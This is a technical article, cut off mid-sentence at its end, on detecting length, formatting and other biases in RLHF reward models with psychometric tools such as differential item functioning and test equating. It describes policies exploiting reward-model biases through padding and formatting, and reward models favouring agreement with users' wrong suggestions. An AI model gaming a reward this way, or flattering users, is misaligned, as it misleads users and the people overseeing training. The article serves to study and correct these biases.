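# Test equating and item bias methods for removing length and format effects from reward models

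## What are reward models, and how do length and format distort their scores?

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt, and the score should predict how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text and imitate written demonstrations. The language model they train or select to score well on the reward model is called the policy.

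Reward scores usually rise with the quality of a response, but they often also vary with its length, its use of bold text and how confident it sounds. A measurable feature that should not in itself affect the score is called a nuisance covariate. Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because equally able students should get equal scores on a school test whatever group they belong to and whichever version they take.

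### Training on pairs of responses

People can compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better. To build the reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add a part that produces a single number, r(x, y), for response y. The Bradley-Terry model then turns two scores into a probability:

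P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other)).

Liu and colleagues use a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives that answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The predicted probability that the rater prefers GPT-4's answer is then σ(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters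 to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model gets wrong.

The preferred answer here is the correct one, but it is also longer (33 words against two) and includes a caveat. This comparison can't separate the effects of correctness, length and the caveat, and a parameter change that rewards length lowers the loss just as one that rewards accuracy does. Only other pairs, in which the shorter answer won, can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for accuracy.

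The loss depends only on score differences. Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.4, and the probability is still 0.69. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) writes it as C(x) and shows that r(x, y) + C(x) fits the preference data exactly as well as r(x, y). A trained network has some value of C(x) for each prompt, but the comparisons do not determine it, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. Two reward models can also give the same probability for every pair but different raw scores for every response, which makes the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* deals with this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

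### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. C(x) doesn't affect the choice because all n responses share it. The size of the winning margin doesn't affect it either, so a small bias can matter a good deal. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers on why leaves change colour. The long one has bold phrases and an invented "autumn hormone", while the short one is plain and correct. A reward model named FsfairX scored them −3.0312 and −3.0468 respectively. Under Bradley-Terry, those scores imply only a 50.4% chance that a rater prefers the long answer, but best-of-two selection returns that false answer every time.

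Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average r(x, y) − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable near the kind of text it has seen. C(x) again makes no difference, because it adds the same amount whatever the policy writes.

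The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a penalty weight τ of 0.04. With that weight, an undeserved bonus of 0.1 for length multiplies a response's probability, relative to that of a response without the bonus, by exp(2.5), or about 12. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but it shifts probabilities in the same direction.

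Singhal and colleagues also trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three preference datasets, some with a learned reward model and others with a score that depended only on how close the response came to a target length. Simulated annotators compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons and the policy trained with the reward model won 58%. On RLCD, a dialogue set, the length-only policy won 64% and the other 63%. When the researchers compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the increase in reward on WebGPT remained, but about half remained on the third dataset, which consists of technical questions.

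Even then, length did not explain everything. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training, but those answers won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the policy toward descriptive text. The simulated annotators may also have preferred longer answers. A comparison with the training data is more informative about the reward model, and it shows that training turned a mild preference for length into a strong one. The longer WebGPT response was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length among responses to the same prompt.

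### How large the biases are now

Developers have since curated their data against length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked the result in March 2026 on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. At the time, one of the Skywork models led the RewardBench2 benchmark, which measures how often reward models rank the better response first.

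Their main test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because a maths solution can be made longer without becoming less correct. For each problem they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model free of length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose. The table gives those two rates and two correlations between score and length. The RewardBench2 correlation pools responses to all prompts, while the AlpacaEval correlation compares 64 responses to the same prompt, drawn from a set of open-ended instructions.

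| Reward model | Correct chosen, concise | Correct chosen, verbose | Correlation, pooled (RewardBench2) | Correlation, same prompt (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

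The DeBERTa model has the older bias toward long answers. It cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, and seems accurate only when the correct solution is longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and the AllenAI model loses 25 points when the correct solution is wordy. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, which seems likely. A rewrite nearly three times as long may be worse in other ways, so some loss of score could be deserved, but it is harder to justify scoring it below a wrong solution.

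Oddly, the same four models have clearly positive pooled correlations. But pooled correlations are a poor guide to bias because they mix prompts with different arbitrary constants C(x), and some prompts call for longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.32 with prompts pooled and 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Even the 0.10 may partly reflect longer responses that really were better.

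Formatting has been studied less. Shinoda and colleagues split the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, by whether the better response had more or less of a given feature. The reward model FsfairX scored the better response higher in 95.1% of pairs when that response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. Its accuracy was 90.8% when the better response had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. The difficulty of the pairs is by itself a weak explanation for FsfairX's length gap, because another reward model, GRM, scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same length split.

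Fein and colleagues found several other biases in all five of their models:

- **Hedging.** Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" cut accuracy by 22.6 points on average.
- **Position.** When a question listed its options in a sentence, the DeBERTa model did better if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first.
- **Agreement with the user.** On questions that a reward model could answer correctly unaided, it still sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.
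- **Model style.** Scores correlated with how closely a text matched the habits of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.37. In all five reward models, text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher.

Fein and colleagues removed simple linear signals from the reward models' internal activations, which mostly reduced the effects of length, hedging and position. The effects of agreement and style were harder to reduce, and trying to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions tended to reduce agreement with right ones as well.

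### The same problem in school tests

A correlation between score and length doesn't show whether long responses score higher because they are better or because they are long. Psychometricians face a similar question when groups of students get different test results. They call the quality that a score should measure, such as mathematical ability, the construct. Impact is a difference in results between groups that reflects a real difference on the construct. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference in results on an item, usually a single test question, between students from different groups who are equal on the construct. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, sum up the distinction as the need to compare the comparable.

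The raw gap between groups can overstate or understate DIF, as in a 31-question maths test that Briggs analyses in *Differential Item Functioning*. On question 26, 36.2% of male and 30.3% of female students answered correctly, which puts the male students' odds of success about 30% higher. Among students with similar total scores, the advantage was about 10%, well within what chance would produce. Much of the raw gap was therefore impact, provided that the total score is a fair measure of ability. On question 12 the raw gap was smaller, with 79.1% of female and 76.0% of male students answering correctly. But the male students had slightly higher totals overall, and among students with similar totals the female students' odds were about 55% higher, which Briggs classes as moderate DIF.

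Briggs adds that differential item functioning (DIF) does not prove that a test question is biased, because the question may draw on a second skill that the test is meant to measure. Similarly, a reward model that scores formatted responses higher is not necessarily biased, since a numbered list can make a set of instructions better.

Tests also come in several versions, or forms, which are never equally hard. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, imagines a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, on a new form. The students may have improved, the new form may be easier, or both, and the two averages alone don't show which. If two applicants for one scholarship took different forms, the higher score might only reflect an easier form.

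Equating converts scores on one form of a test into equivalent scores on another. If the new form is one point easier throughout, a 29 on it counts as a 28 on the old one. Equating has to separate the difficulty of the form from the ability of the people who took it. Kolen explains that rescaling each sitting to the same average, say 50, fails to do this. If stronger students come in August, a given student gets a better result by taking the test in February, and any real rise in achievement disappears from the record. Because equating adjusts only for difficulty, it cannot make two tests of different content interchangeable.

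## What in a reward model corresponds to an item, a test taker and a test form?

Psychometric methods start from a table. For a school test, each row is a student, each column is a question, and each cell records whether the student got that question right. Another column gives the student's group or test form. A reward model has no students or questions, so to use these methods, we have to decide what fills each role. There are at least four reasonable ways to do this, which lead to different methods. All of them depend on what counts as an unbiased reward score.

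### Measurement invariance

The usual formal definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith, who called the property measurement invariance in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993). As Wu, Li and Zumbo set it out, an observed variable Y is measurement invariant with respect to a group variable G if

F(y | η, g) = F(y | η) for all values of y, η and g.

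Here F is the probability distribution of the observed score, η is the unobserved quantity that the score measures, and g is the group. Under this definition, if we know a student's ability, also knowing the student's group does not improve a prediction of the score. The definition still allows for impact, which is a difference in scores between groups that comes from a difference in ability.

For a reward model, the observed score is r, the unobserved quantity is the quality q of the response, and the group is its length ℓ:

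F(r | q, ℓ, x) = F(r | q, x).

A reward model always scores a given response the same, so the distribution here is over different responses of equal quality. The prompt x appears on both sides because the arbitrary constant C(x) varies by prompt.

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple linear version, which for a reward model becomes r = α + λq + ε, where r is the reward and q is the quality of the response. Invariance requires the intercept α, the slope λ and the distribution of the noise ε to be the same at every length. If only α differs, long responses get the same bonus or penalty whatever their quality. If λ differs too, the bias depends on quality. For example, if short responses score q and long ones score 0.5 + 0.5q, a long response gains 0.5 when q is 0, gains nothing when q is 1 and loses 0.5 when q is 2.

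Psychometricians also use weaker conditions, such as metric invariance, which requires only equal slopes. This is too weak for a reward model because a flat bonus for length satisfies it and can still decide which response wins best-of-n selection. Fein and colleagues used a more practical condition in their maths test, with correctness as a proxy for quality, and did not require scores to be unrelated to length overall.

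### One score per response

Nobody observes q directly. In school testing, the best available measure of the ability behind a question is often the test that contains it, as *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) explains. In the maths test that Briggs analysed, the total score was the matching criterion, the measure used to judge which test takers are equally able. Dorans and Schmitt (1991), in *Constructed Response and Differential Item Functioning*, note that a DIF analysis needs both a rule for scoring the item and a variable to match on. An ordinary reward model provides only the score, because it gives one number per response and there are no other items to add up into a matching variable.

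Matching responses on their reward score can't reveal length bias. Two responses that both score 1.2 have a score difference of zero whatever their lengths, so every reward model would pass the test, however biased. Scores on other prompts can't be used for matching either, because each response answers only one prompt and the constant C(x) differs between prompts.

Essay and speaking tests have nearly the same problem. *Constructed-Response (CR) Differential Item Functioning (DIF) Evaluations* (Moses, 2013) reports that most programmes at the Educational Testing Service do not routinely check such tasks for DIF, partly because staff are unsure what to match on. Moses tried four matching methods on the TOEIC English test, all based on the total score. In one of its eight writing tasks, a reply to a written request marked out of 4, women averaged 0.36 points more than men. Depending on the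 method, women scored from 0.20 points lower to 0.24 points higher than matched men. The two methods with the most support in the literature gave differences of −0.04 and 0.12. The other seven tasks were a poor guide to ability, with a reliability of only 0.31 where 1 is perfect, but a reward model has no other tasks to match on.

Chen, Liu and Zumbo (2018) describe researchers using outside measures, such as scores in related subjects, for tests with only one or two tasks. But an outside measure can be a bad match for the construct. *Assessing Differential Item Functioning in Direct Writing Assessments* (Welch and Miller, 1995) compared internal and external criteria on a writing test, and the results generally did not support the external criterion.

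No published study appears to have run a standard DIF test for length on a reward model that gives a single score. The closest work concerns rubrics, benchmarks and language models used as judges. All of it avoids the problem of having only one score by adding measurements. The table shows four ways to arrange them.

| Rows | Columns | One cell | Comparison | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Raters, including the reward model | A score or rating | Short and long responses | Differential rater functioning |
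| Responses | Rubric criteria | Criterion met or not | Short and long responses | Ordinary DIF |
| Reward models | Benchmark pairs | Better response chosen or not | Families of reward models | Ordinary DIF |
| Responses | Length bands, formats or reward models, as test forms | A score | One form and another | Equating |

### The reward model as a rater

Scores on essay tests depend on the examiner as well as the question. Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater is more severe or more lenient toward one kind of work than toward other work of equal quality. If the reward model is the examiner and responses are the essays, length can define the groups. Other columns of the table must then hold ratings of the same responses by people or other models for comparison.

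Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, ran a test like this on nine language models, though not for length. The models answered ten survey questions about the hatefulness of each of 5,990 social-media comments. Sachdeva and Boudol analysed the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, which has separate terms for the comment, the question and the severity of the rater. They then added a term for each pairing of a model with a targeted group. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models, for instance, had a lower threshold for rating comments about Muslims as hateful.

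Sachdeva and Boudol could compare equally hateful comments because they fixed each comment's score at a value estimated from human ratings. Those ratings served as the anchor, meaning measurements that the analyst assumes are free of the bias being tested. Human ratings of quality could anchor the same test for a reward model, with length bands in place of the target groups. The test would measure how much more the reward model favors long responses than the human raters do. If the raters also overvalue length, the test would not detect the bias they share with the reward model.

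*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses a regression that comes closest to a length test of this kind. The study's ratings measure how appropriate language learners' requests are, and some link between length and score is legitimate because supportive phrases add words. The analysis subtracts the average human rating from the language models' combined rating and regresses the difference on length. In simulated data with a built-in length effect, the difference grew by 0.23 scale points for every extra 9.5 words (one standard deviation). Earlier checks of reliability and agreement had not detected the effect. Because the data were simulated, the result is evidence that the regression can detect a known bias, but it does not estimate the bias in real judges.

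The Rasch version would need some changes because it is designed for ordered categories, while reward scores are continuous. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, applies it to five-category ratings of summaries on several dimensions. An ordinary reward model has only one dimension, so the term for the question or dimension would drop out.

### Rubric criteria as items

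Some developers build the reward from a rubric, a list of things that a good response to a particular prompt should contain or avoid. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model judges whether each response meets each criterion. The judgments form a table of zeros and ones, like the results of a school test, so analysts can apply ordinary DIF methods to it directly. For each criterion, an analyst would check whether long responses meet it more often than short ones that do equally well on the other criteria.

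Yazdani and colleagues did not run that test. They used item response theory (IRT), which models the chance of passing an item from a latent trait and the properties of the item, to turn the verdicts into a reward. Their training used eight responses per prompt, and in a related analysis, 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. The test can't detect a difference between long and short responses on such criteria. Sampling more responses per prompt would help, as would using criteria that apply to many prompts. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses such shared criteria to put documents retrieved for different queries on one scale.

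A more basic limit is that DIF finds only criteria that behave differently from the rest. If the judge scores long responses slightly too high on every criterion, the total on the other criteria is also inflated, so no criterion stands out.

An experiment by Yazdani and colleagues suggests that IRT scoring has the same weakness. They corrupted the judge's verdicts and measured how much of the original training signal survived. When the errors affected only some criteria, the IRT score preserved the signal better than a simple count of criteria met, by 1.3 to 5.1 points. The simple count did better, by 0.8 to 1.2 points, when the errors were random across all criteria or were lenient verdicts tied to response length. IRT assumes that verdicts on different criteria are independent once quality is known (local independence). Leniency that depends on length breaks this assumption because it shifts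 many verdicts in the same direction, and the IRT model can attribute that shared shift to quality.

### Reward models as test takers

A benchmark such as RewardBench2 reverses the roles, making the reward model the test taker and each pair or set of responses an item. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, assembled a table of this kind from 20,986 items and 114 models, six of them reward models. Relative to their own averages, the reward models did better on preference benchmarks and worse on factual multiple-choice questions.

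That is a difference between whole sets of items. A DIF analysis would test individual items, for example by checking whether reward models trained on one dataset miss a particular pair more often than equally accurate models trained on another. Six reward models are too few for this, but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied DIF analysis to language models on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. It compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on 398 items. A Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard DIF method, flagged 13 items when models were matched on overall refusal ability. It flagged one when models were matched on a separate scale for each of three request types (direct, embedded in a longer scenario, and copyright).

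The overall score may have mixed several abilities. But the narrower scales were built from the items being tested, so they could also have absorbed real differences between the developers. Stewart and colleagues accept that their data cannot show which explanation is right. They add that models from one developer share training pipelines and so are not independent test takers, which may have inflated the number of original flags. Their comparison of closed and open models shows impact without detected DIF. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no item was flagged after matching.

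For length bias, this arrangement has two drawbacks. If all reward models favour long responses, pairs in which the short response is better will look hard, and no family of models will differ noticeably from the others. Also, flags apply to pairs rather than individual responses, so a developer may be able to use them to choose which pairs to inspect, but not to work out how much to subtract from a long response's score.

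Inspection is still worthwhile because the label may be wrong. Land and Bikel found that in some pairs from RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, the response labeled better is so short that its brevity can be a bigger problem than the flaw planted in the detailed alternative. A reward model that picks the longer response in these pairs may be right.

### Lengths, formats or reward models as test forms

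Equating is fairly easy when the test forms are two reward models, because both can score every response. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar design for benchmarks. It gives every subset of questions to the same language models and links the subsets using the models' average level and spread. But equating two reward models does not remove length bias. If both score long responses too high, the converted scores for those responses will also be too high.

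Length bands can also be treated as test forms, so that a score of 3 in the long band might convert to 2.6 in the short one. But each response has only one length, so it is scored on only one form, and the gap between the band averages mixes length bias with real differences in quality. Connecting the bands requires an anchor, such as human ratings or versions of the same answer at two lengths. Formatting is often easier to handle, because an editor can remove bold type or headings without changing the words.

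The forms must also measure the same construct. *Dual Optimal* (2026) has the same two judges score the same responses on four dimensions, and concludes that a one-unit difference means the same thing on each. A shared set of responses can fix the zero point and unit of each scale, but it cannot make scores for different qualities interchangeable, which is the limit Kolen set for equating.

### Length is unlike a demographic group

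DIF methods were developed for groups such as race and sex, and length differs from these in ways that affect every arrangement above. The first difference is that length is continuous, so sorting responses into groups requires a cut-off. A cut-off at 200 words separates a 199-word response from a 201-word one but groups the 201-word response with one of 900 words. Regression on length avoids the cut-off but requires an assumption about the shape of the effect, and a reward model could favour extra words up to a point and penalise them beyond it.

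The writer of a response chooses its length, often for good reasons. A test taker's sex is not part of their mathematical ability, but a response's length is tied to its quality, because the response needs words to convey its content and conciseness may itself be part of quality. Deciding whether two responses of different lengths are equally good therefore requires judging how the extra words affect quality.

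Researchers can change a response's length, but not a student's background. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language-model judges on 50 pairs in which the longer response elaborated on the shorter without adding facts. Three judges favored the longer response, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favored the shorter one, at −0.12. In other pairs, the shorter response was a truncated version, and these four judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. Researchers can therefore distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness, at least in pairs designed for that purpose.

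A policy can also change length. One trained on a biased reward model can learn to write at whatever length scores best, whereas a student cannot join another demographic group to gain marks. Meredith's definition concerns subgroups of a given parent population, and training replaces that population. A developer checks the reward model on a fixed set of responses (the audit distribution), but the trained policy produces a different set (the policy-induced distribution). Extra words that mostly carried useful detail in the audit distribution may be padding in the policy-induced one, so a reward model can satisfy the definition in the audit but violate it after training.

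## How do standard DIF tests work on a reward model's decisions?

Most DIF tests need a table of passes and failures, but a reward model gives continuous scores. An analyst can convert these scores by choosing one fixed reference response for each prompt and counting a response as a pass if the reward model scores it above the reference. The arbitrary constant C(x) adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which responses pass. A single reward score comes with no other items to match on, so the analyst matches responses on human ratings instead.

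Take an invented example in which people have rated 450 long and 450 short responses as low, middle or high in quality.

| Human rating | Long responses that pass | Short responses that pass | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 1.71 |
| Middle | 90 of 150 (60%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 1.50 |
| High | 160 of 200 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 1.71 |
| All | 280 of 450 (62%) | 185 of 450 (41%) | 2.36 |

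The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. They are 280/170, or 1.65, for long responses and 185/265, or 0.70, for short ones, so the unmatched odds ratio is 2.36. But the long responses are also better overall, since 200 have a high rating, compared with 100 of the short ones. Among responses with the same rating, the gap in pass rates is 10 percentage points rather than 21.

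The long and short responses should answer the same prompts. If most of the long ones came from prompts with weak references, they would pass more often for that reason alone. Asking the raters to judge each response against the same reference would also help.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel published their method in 1959 for use in biostatistics, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discuss its use on test questions. It treats each rating level, or stratum, as a separate two-by-two table and estimates a single odds ratio α for all of them:

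α = Σ (a_k · d_k / n_k) / Σ (b_k · c_k / n_k).

In stratum k, a_k long responses pass and b_k fail, c_k short responses pass and d_k fail, and n_k is the total. In the example, the top of the fraction is

30·160/300 + 90·75/300 + 160·30/300 = 54.5,

and the bottom is

70·40/300 + 60·75/300 + 40·70/300 = 33.7.

The matched odds ratio is therefore 1.62, meaning that long responses have 62% higher odds of passing than short ones with the same human rating. On a logarithmic scale, matching removes a little under half of the raw effect.

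To test whether the rest could be due to chance, the analyst calculates how many long responses would pass if length made no difference within a stratum. In the low stratum, 70 of 300 responses pass, so about 23.3 of the 100 long ones would be expected to pass, and 30 do. Over all three strata, the excess is 20.8 passes, with a variance of 42.6. The test statistic is (20.8 − 0.5)² / 42.6 = 9.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

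The Educational Testing Service (ETS) puts the odds ratio on its own "delta" scale:

Δ = −2.35 · ln(α).

By convention, the reference group is the one that analysts expect to have the advantage, and a negative Δ means that it does. With long responses as the reference group, Δ is −1.13. ETS sorts items by the absolute value:

- **A (negligible):** below 1.
- **B (moderate):** from 1 to just under 1.5.
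- **C (large):** 1.5 or more.

The example falls into category B. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates the category boundaries into pass rates. If half of the favoured group passes, about 39% of equally able members of the other group pass when Δ is 1 in size, and about 35% pass when it is 1.5.

The categories also require statistical significance, according to *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a help page for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps. A B item's DIF estimate must differ significantly from zero, and a C item's must be significantly larger than the A/B boundary. With 900 responses, a C item's estimate would therefore have to reach about 1.7, not just 1.5. This rule makes false C flags rare, but Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*,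 found that it often has a low detection rate even in large samples.

### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss a bias that changes direction with quality. Suppose the low stratum stays as it is, but half of each group passes in the middle stratum. In the high stratum, 140 of 200 long responses pass, compared with 80 of 100 short ones. Long responses then pass 10 percentage points more often than short ones in the low stratum and 10 points less often in the high stratum. The two effects cancel, so α is exactly 1.

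Swaminathan and Rogers proposed a regression in 1990 that can detect this pattern. It compares three models of the log odds of passing, which Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, writes as

M0: β0 + β1·T

M1: β0 + β1·T + β2·G

M2: β0 + β1·T + β2·G + β3·T·G.

T is the total score in a school test, but here it is the human rating, coded −1, 0 or 1. G is 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones. If M1 fits significantly better than M0, there is uniform DIF, meaning that one group has the same advantage in log odds at every level of quality. If M2 fits significantly better than M1, there is nonuniform DIF, meaning that the advantage depends on quality.

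In the original table, β2 is 0.48, which gives the same odds ratio as before, 1.62. The interaction β3 is −0.04 with a standard error of 0.20, so there is no sign of nonuniform DIF. In the altered table, β2 is zero and β3 is −0.54. Each additional rating level raises the log odds of passing by 1.39 for short responses but only 0.85 for long ones, so the reward model is worse at distinguishing good responses from bad ones when they are long. Subtracting a fixed amount from every long response's score would not fix this.

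Paek simulated a 41-question test with 100 to 500 people per group and found that separate tests for uniform and nonuniform DIF detected more DIF than a single test for both. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two fitted models explain the data, also did better than the Wald test that Swaminathan and Rogers had used. For uniform DIF, the Mantel-Haenszel statistic is almost identical to the score test, another standard regression test, so an analyst loses little by using the simpler Mantel-Haenszel method if the bias is uniform. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) warns that the Mantel-Haenszel test is not designed for DIF that varies with the trait.

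### SIBTEST

SIBTEST, short for simultaneous item bias test, gives its result as a difference in pass rates, which is easier to interpret than an odds ratio. Shealy and Stout introduced it in 1993 in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*. Its basic estimate is

β̂ = Σ p_k · (pass rate of long responses in stratum k − pass rate of short responses in stratum k),

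where p_k is the share of responses in stratum k. The gap is 0.10 in every stratum of the original table, so β̂ is 0.10.

Matching scores contain error, so when one group is better on average, its members tend to be slightly better than members of the other group with the same score. In *SIBTEST*, Stout and Roussos describe a regression correction that uses the reliability of the matching score. The analyst can't estimate that reliability from one human rating per response, so the correction needs several ratings of at least some responses.

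SIBTEST can also test several items together. A developer with a rubric reward could use it to check whether a set of criteria together favours long responses, even if each criterion's bias is too small to detect on its own. The matching score must come from outside the set. Chang, Mazzeo and Roussos (1995), in *Detecting DIF for Polytomously Scored Items*, extended the method to items with graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

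The basic version gives zero for the altered table, because the gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 cancel. Crossing SIBTEST solves this by reversing the sign of the gaps above the estimated crossing point, which gives 0.067. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* compared SIBTEST with logistic regression in 384 simulated conditions and found them equally powerful at detecting nonuniform DIF.

SIBTEST has its own boundaries between categories A, B and C, originally 0.059 and 0.088, which would put the worked example in C. Cichrová and colleagues found that those values did not align with the delta scale. They simulated 1,008 settings 1,000 times each and proposed 0.085 and 0.122, which puts the example in B, in agreement with the Mantel-Haenszel result. They advise against using β̂ with samples below 500 for uniform DIF or 1,000 for nonuniform DIF.

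Even with the revised boundaries, methods can disagree about an item's category. Cichrová and colleagues analysed a biology question about childhood diseases from a Czech medical school's admission test, comparing 484 male and 923 female applicants. The Mantel-Haenszel Δ had an absolute value of 1.44, which falls in category B, while the equivalent from logistic regression was 1.52, which falls in category C. In their simulations of uniform DIF, Mantel-Haenszel boundaries put 83% of truly large effects in the right category but only 41% of moderate ones. Small samples probably account for many of the errors. A developer should therefore report the estimate with a confidence interval rather than rely on the category.

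### Large samples and small effects

A significance test shows only whether an effect can be distinguished from zero, and almost any effect can be with enough data. Suppose 51% of long responses and 50% of equally good short ones pass. With 450 responses in each group, that gap could easily arise by chance. With 20,000 in each group, it is significant at the 5% level, but the absolute value of Δ is only 0.09, less than a tenth of the threshold for category B.

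Cichrová and colleagues show the same thing in a health survey of 180,553 adolescents. They compared 15-year-olds with 11-year-olds on eight symptoms, matching them on total symptom score. Two tests flagged the same six symptoms for uniform DIF. Backache was one of the six, but its Δ of 0.66 is negligible. Sleeping difficulties had a Δ of 1.66, and at an average total score, 83% of 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping, compared with 70% of 11-year-olds.

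Large samples can also make small faults in the matching statistically significant. In one simulation with 10,000 people per group and strong DIF in some questions, the test flagged 36% of the questions that had no DIF, probably because the biased questions had slightly distorted the total score. All of these false alarms had negligible effect sizes, so an analyst who also checked effect size would have dismissed them.

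Developers should therefore judge DIF by effect size, but the ETS boundaries may be too lenient for a reward model. Testers ignore category A DIF because a negligible bias in one question hardly changes a student's total score. A reward model's score is usually the whole reward, with no other questions to dilute the bias, and reinforcement learning can greatly amplify even a small bias. Developers instead need a boundary based on how much a bias would change the policy's output.

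The number of responses can also overstate the evidence. Ten responses to each of 90 prompts amount to fewer than 900 independent observations, because responses to the same prompt share a reference and a subject. Resampling whole prompts rather than single responses gives confidence intervals that better account for this dependence.

### Continuous length and several features

Logistic regression doesn't need length bands. An analyst can replace G with the length ℓ itself:

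log odds of passing = β0 + β1·T + β2·ℓ + β3·T·ℓ.

A squared term or a flexible curve allows for a length effect that levels off or reverses. Some prompts call for longer answers, so it makes sense to measure length relative to other responses to the same prompt. *Play Favorites* (2025) does this by subtracting the prompt's average length and dividing by the standard deviation. It uses this measure in a regression of language-model judges' scores, with human ratings as the reference. The study mainly tested whether judges favour responses from their own model or model family. The judges' scores rose with length, but controlling for length barely changed the estimates of favouritism, so length does not explain them.

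The human ratings are essential in such a regression. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, length correlated at 0.56 with the language models' scores, but also at 0.38 with the human scores. Treating all of the 0.56 correlation as bias would penalise responses for useful content.

When length is continuous, however, the ETS category depends on how large a length difference the analyst compares. Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.25 to the log odds of passing at a given human rating. Comparing responses 100 words apart gives an absolute Δ of 0.59, which is category A, but comparing responses 300 words apart gives 1.76, which is category C. The analyst has to choose a difference that matters in practice, such as the typical difference in length before and after training. Cichrová and colleagues leave continuous covariates to future work.

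Long responses usually have more headings and bold phrases, so testing each feature separately could attribute an effect of length to bold text. Putting all the features in one regression helps, but if nearly every long response is also heavily formatted, the data provide little evidence about which feature is responsible. Edited pairs that change one feature at a time provide better evidence.

Moderated nonlinear factor analysis extends the regression to several features and several measurements of quality. For measurement j of response i, a simple version is

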